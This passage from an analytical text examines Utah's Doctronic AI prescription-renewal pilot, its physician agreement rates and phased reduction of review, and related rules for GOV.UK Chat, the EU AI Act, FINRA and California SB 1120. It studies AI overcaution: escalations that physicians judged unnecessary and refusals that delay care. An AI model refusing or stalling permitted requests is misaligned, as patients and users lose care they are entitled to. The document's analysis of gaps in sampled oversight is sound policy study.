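Utah is testing an AI system for prescription renewals, where both kinds of error can injure someone. The system, made by Doctronic, interviews patients who want a renewal, and then either recommends it or escalates the request to a physician. State law reserves this decision for licensed professionals, but Utah's AI office can suspend such rules for a trial. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed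 in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, and escalates if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and whether the drug still works. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Unusual or complex cases go to a physician, and so does any patient who asks for one.

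A recommended renewal is roughly equivalent to a verifier's approval, and an escalation to a deferral. But Doctronic's AI makes the decision itself instead of checking one made by another system. The agreement also provides for a language model to review every conversation for monitoring, but renewals don't have to pass that review.

### The first five months

Utah published its first results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

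Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Applied to 1,000 requests, these percentages give the following numbers:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, first physician agreed | 655 | 65.5% |
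| Renewal recommended, first physician wanted more information | 65 | 6.5% |
| – of these, still in doubt after the second review | 22 | 2.2% |
| Escalated, physician agreed | 193 | 19.3% |
| Escalated, physician found this overly cautious | 87 | 8.7% |

The last two rows depend on the 69/31 split holding for every escalation. It may not, because Fierce Healthcare reports the split for "clinical escalations", and some patients reach a physician because they asked for one.

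If the physicians were right, Doctronic's AI recommended about 88% of the appropriate renewals, whereas Amazon's verifier had a recall of 14.9% at its strictest setting. But the AI's soundness would be 93.5% by the first physician's judgement and 97.8% after the second review, both below Amazon's 99% target. Letting the AI renew prescriptions without review would save money only if a wrong renewal cost less than about 11 physician reviews, or about 33 if the second review is more accurate.

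However, the physicians' verdicts are an imperfect measure of error. A physician who asks for a blood test has not found that the renewal is wrong. Physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the AI and the physician could agree on a dangerous renewal. According to meeting minutes published by the State of Utah, Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, pointed out that the AI's assessment can be only as good as the information it receives, and that patients may omit part of their history.

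The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only the recommendations that the first physician had questioned. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 recommendations that the first accepted, and had questioned 5% of them, another 33 renewals would have been in dispute. A fairer test would send a random sample of all recommendations to two physicians who could not see each other's verdicts.

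In most of the questioned cases, the second physician disagreed with the first. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that some of the 9% reflects ordinary differences of opinion between physicians. But two physicians can agree because both renew too readily, so the AI's matching their agreement rate does not prove that the renewals were safe.

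Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. If the sample were 250 requests, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 5% to 14% for the 9%, and about 1% to 6% for the 3% left after the second review. The five-month figures were still the latest when Fierce Healthcare reported on the pilot in August.

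Doctronic's disagreements with physicians seem to have been mild. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had classified the disagreements as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to make the system fail found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. At that stage, though, a physician had to authorise every prescription, so the absence of serious incidents is weak evidence about what would happen without one.

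### From checking every renewal to sampling

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase one, a physician can stop a wrong renewal before the patient gets the drug. In phase two, the patient may already have taken it before the physician reads the case. In phase three, nobody reviews most renewals. If 3% of 10,000 renewals were wrong, a random sample of 5–10% would include only about 15 to 30 of the 300 wrong renewals. The sample could still show that the error rate had risen, but a company that reviews only its deferred answers would not discover this. Pharmacists can also send any renewal back to a Doctronic physician.

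Accounts differ on when phase one ends. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, said the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class would be reviewed, after which the AI would handle that class alone. The signed agreement refers twice to the first 250 patients and sets no separate quota for any class. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also puts the threshold at 250 patients.

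The difference matters because the agreement's list of about 190 drugs covers at least nine classes. A quota for each class would require physicians to check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance, including 250 for blood thinners and related drugs. A total of 250 patients would average little more than one per drug, and physicians might see only a handful of blood thinner renewals before phase two.

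Phase two is also less certain than it appears in the table. The agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will have 10% of them checked. The state may have changed the plan, since the director of the AI office can amend it in writing. Checking only 10% would remove most of the protection those 1,000 patients were due under the agreement.

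The agreement lists how often physicians agree as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Utah's next renewal pilot is with Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines. For that pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of the first threshold, as would its 97% after a second review.

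Even Legion's stricter test leaves some uncertainty. Four disagreements in 250 requests would pass, but the true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 3.6%, by the one-sided 95% bound described earlier. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 requests would also pass, with an upper bound of about 1.6%. The choice of threshold now affects more than one company, since the state had four medical AI pilots by October 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

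### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board complained that it had heard about the agreement only once the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new interactions, and decide whether the dose is still right. Without this review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

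In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Smith gave the more specific example of blood thinners, which are on the list of eligible drugs but can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that patients' circumstances have changed when he sees them after six months. The American College of Physicians similarly objected to letting an AI approve renewals unless a physician reviews them at the time.

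The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal in phase one. They added that phase two would begin only after the system had shown consistent safety, and that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot for missing safety benchmarks.

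This is a reasonable answer for phase one, but the board was mainly concerned about renewals without a physician's prior approval, which begin in phase two. The state's promise to wait for evidence of safety would be more reassuring if the agreement specified how much evidence is enough.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued on 6 May, proposed stricter rules for the riskiest drugs. It would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting medicines before each refill, and escalate if the patient answers yes to any question. Patients would also need a physician visit at about 90 days and recent laboratory results on file. These rules resemble a threshold that varies by question according to the harm an error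 would cause, because they require more certainty where a wrong renewal would be more harmful.

The memorandum also addresses who pays for mistakes. Doctronic told regulators that it had malpractice insurance, but its terms of service denied liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court enforced such a limit, Doctronic would have less financial reason to avoid wrong renewals, even those that put a patient in hospital. The office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. The tribunal in Moffatt's case likewise made the company responsible for the customer's loss.

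### The harm from a renewal that doesn't happen

A missed prescription renewal can also harm a patient. The US label for apixaban, one of the blood thinners on Doctronic's list, warns that stopping the drug early raises the risk of blood clots. A wrong renewal could cause bleeding and a missed one a stroke, so an AI that escalates every uncertain case isn't automatically safe.

The memorandum cites estimates that patients' failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. Most of this is unrelated to slow renewals. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting a prescription explains about 30% of the problem, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the drug. The AI would not help those patients unless its renewals cost them less. In its update,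 the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of the pilot's benefits.

How much an unnecessary escalation harms a patient depends largely on how soon she can see someone. Doctronic passes escalated patients to a physician on its own telehealth service. If one is available that day, the patient loses little, but a patient who has to find a new doctor could wait much longer. Doctronic cites survey data in which new patients in major US cities waited about 26 days on average for a first appointment, and over 45 days in some markets (Medical Economics, 2026). With the average wait, a patient who had two weeks of tablets left would run out before her appointment.

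Utah's AI office wrote in its data sheet that "for a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome." It added that reducing overcaution would eventually improve access, provided that safety did not suffer, but that it was in no hurry. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. This could avoid up to 87 unnecessary escalations per 1,000 requests, but that figure does not measure how many wrong renewals the adjustment would add.

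In one decision, however, the state accepted a somewhat higher risk of wrong renewals to prevent missed ones. Some critics wanted Doctronic to have access to each patient's full medical record, because pharmacy records do not include recent test results or diagnoses. The memorandum recommends encouraging this access but not requiring it. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and requiring it could shut out many of the people who most need an easier way to renew.

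The office defends this choice by comparing the AI with current practice. In many clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure the error rate of ordinary renewals in the same way as the AI's.

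### A chatbot without a human behind it

The UK government's GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using guidance from the government's website, accepts more errors to answer more questions. Its reported accuracy is 90%, and it answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answers, then out of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. Soundness would then be about 91%, well below Amazon's target.

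When GOV.UK Chat doesn't answer a question, it shows a message and leaves the user to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. No official takes over, so in the terms used here, those 12 questions end in a default message rather than a deferral. The service needs no reviewers to handle them, but the people who asked may never get an answer. Evaluators assess samples of answers to measure quality, but nobody checks individual answers before users read them.

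The service relies on users to check important details and links to the pages behind its answers to help them do so. This seems sensible when someone asks where to find a form, because they will soon notice if the link is wrong. It is less suitable for questions about tax deadlines or conditions for receiving benefits, where someone might discover a mistake only after a penalty or a refused claim. Air Canada's chatbot also linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal did not accept that Moffatt should have read it.

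An overall accuracy of 90% does not show how accurate the chatbot is on each of these two kinds of question. The government would need separate figures for answers that affect money or legal rights, just as Utah has separate rules for blood thinners. It would also need to know how many of the 12 unanswered questions the chatbot would have answered correctly. Without that number, nobody can calculate the chatbot's recall or judge whether it declines too often.

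### What the rules require of human reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. The oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

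For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for some police and border uses. A company could therefore comply with the article while releasing many answers without individual review, as long as its staff could monitor the system and intervene. The article sets no maximum for wrong approvals or wrong refusals, and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

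These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It does not include a chatbot that only explains an airline's refund rules, so Article 14 would probably not apply to the airline in the earlier examples.

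US brokerage firms already have to follow more specific rules from FINRA, the industry body that supervises them. Under Rule 2210, written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a qualified principal (a senior supervisor registered with FINRA) must generally approve it before use. Messages to 25 or fewer are correspondence, which firms must supervise and review under Rule 3110, though they don't have to approve each one in advance.

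FINRA has said that chatbot messages can be either correspondence or retail communications, depending on their content and how many people receive them. An answer composed for one customer would normally be correspondence. A standard answer sent to thousands would be a retail communication, so a principal would have to approve the text in advance. Firms therefore have a reason to use approved wording for common questions, which also means they don't have to check the answer again for each customer.

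FINRA Rule 3110 lets firms concentrate their review of correspondence on the riskiest messages, but they must record who reviewed a message, when, and what action followed. FINRA does not count merely opening a message as reviewing it. However, a record of a proper review doesn't prove that the reviewer would have caught a mistake.

Both FINRA rules mainly address wrong answers that reach investors. Rule 2210 prohibits false, exaggerated and misleading claims, but it does not prohibit a chatbot from declining to answer. The rules therefore give a brokerage a stronger legal reason to prevent false approvals than false rejections, even if it loses customers by refusing to answer.

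### When the law treats refusal as the worse error

California reverses this priority for health insurance. Under SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide whether care is necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

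An insurer's AI that wrongly approves a scan costs the insurer money and may expose the patient to an unnecessary procedure. One that wrongly refuses the scan could leave a cancer undiagnosed. Refusing saves the insurer money, at least in the short term, so it would have a financial incentive to favour the error that harms the patient more. An airline has a similar incentive when a passenger asks for a refund, and if its chatbot wrongly told her she was not eligible, a tribunal might never hear of it.

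An insurer that wanted to automate as much as possible under this law would have the AI pick out requests that clearly meet the criteria and send the rest to a clinician. The law bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care and does not mention approvals, although its requirement that a professional decide on medical necessity could extend to them. Doctronic's system in Utah also sends doubtful cases to a human, but the physician there is mainly meant to prevent harmful approvals, whereas the clinician in California would mainly prevent harmful denials.

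SB 1120 also makes deferral risky, because it bars the AI from causing delay. If an insurer's tool sent 90% of requests to clinicians who had a backlog of several weeks, patients could go without care even though the tool had refused no requests. California generally requires these decisions within five business days, or within 72 hours for urgent cases. An insurer could lawfully use a verifier with low recall there only if it employed enough clinicians to meet those deadlines.
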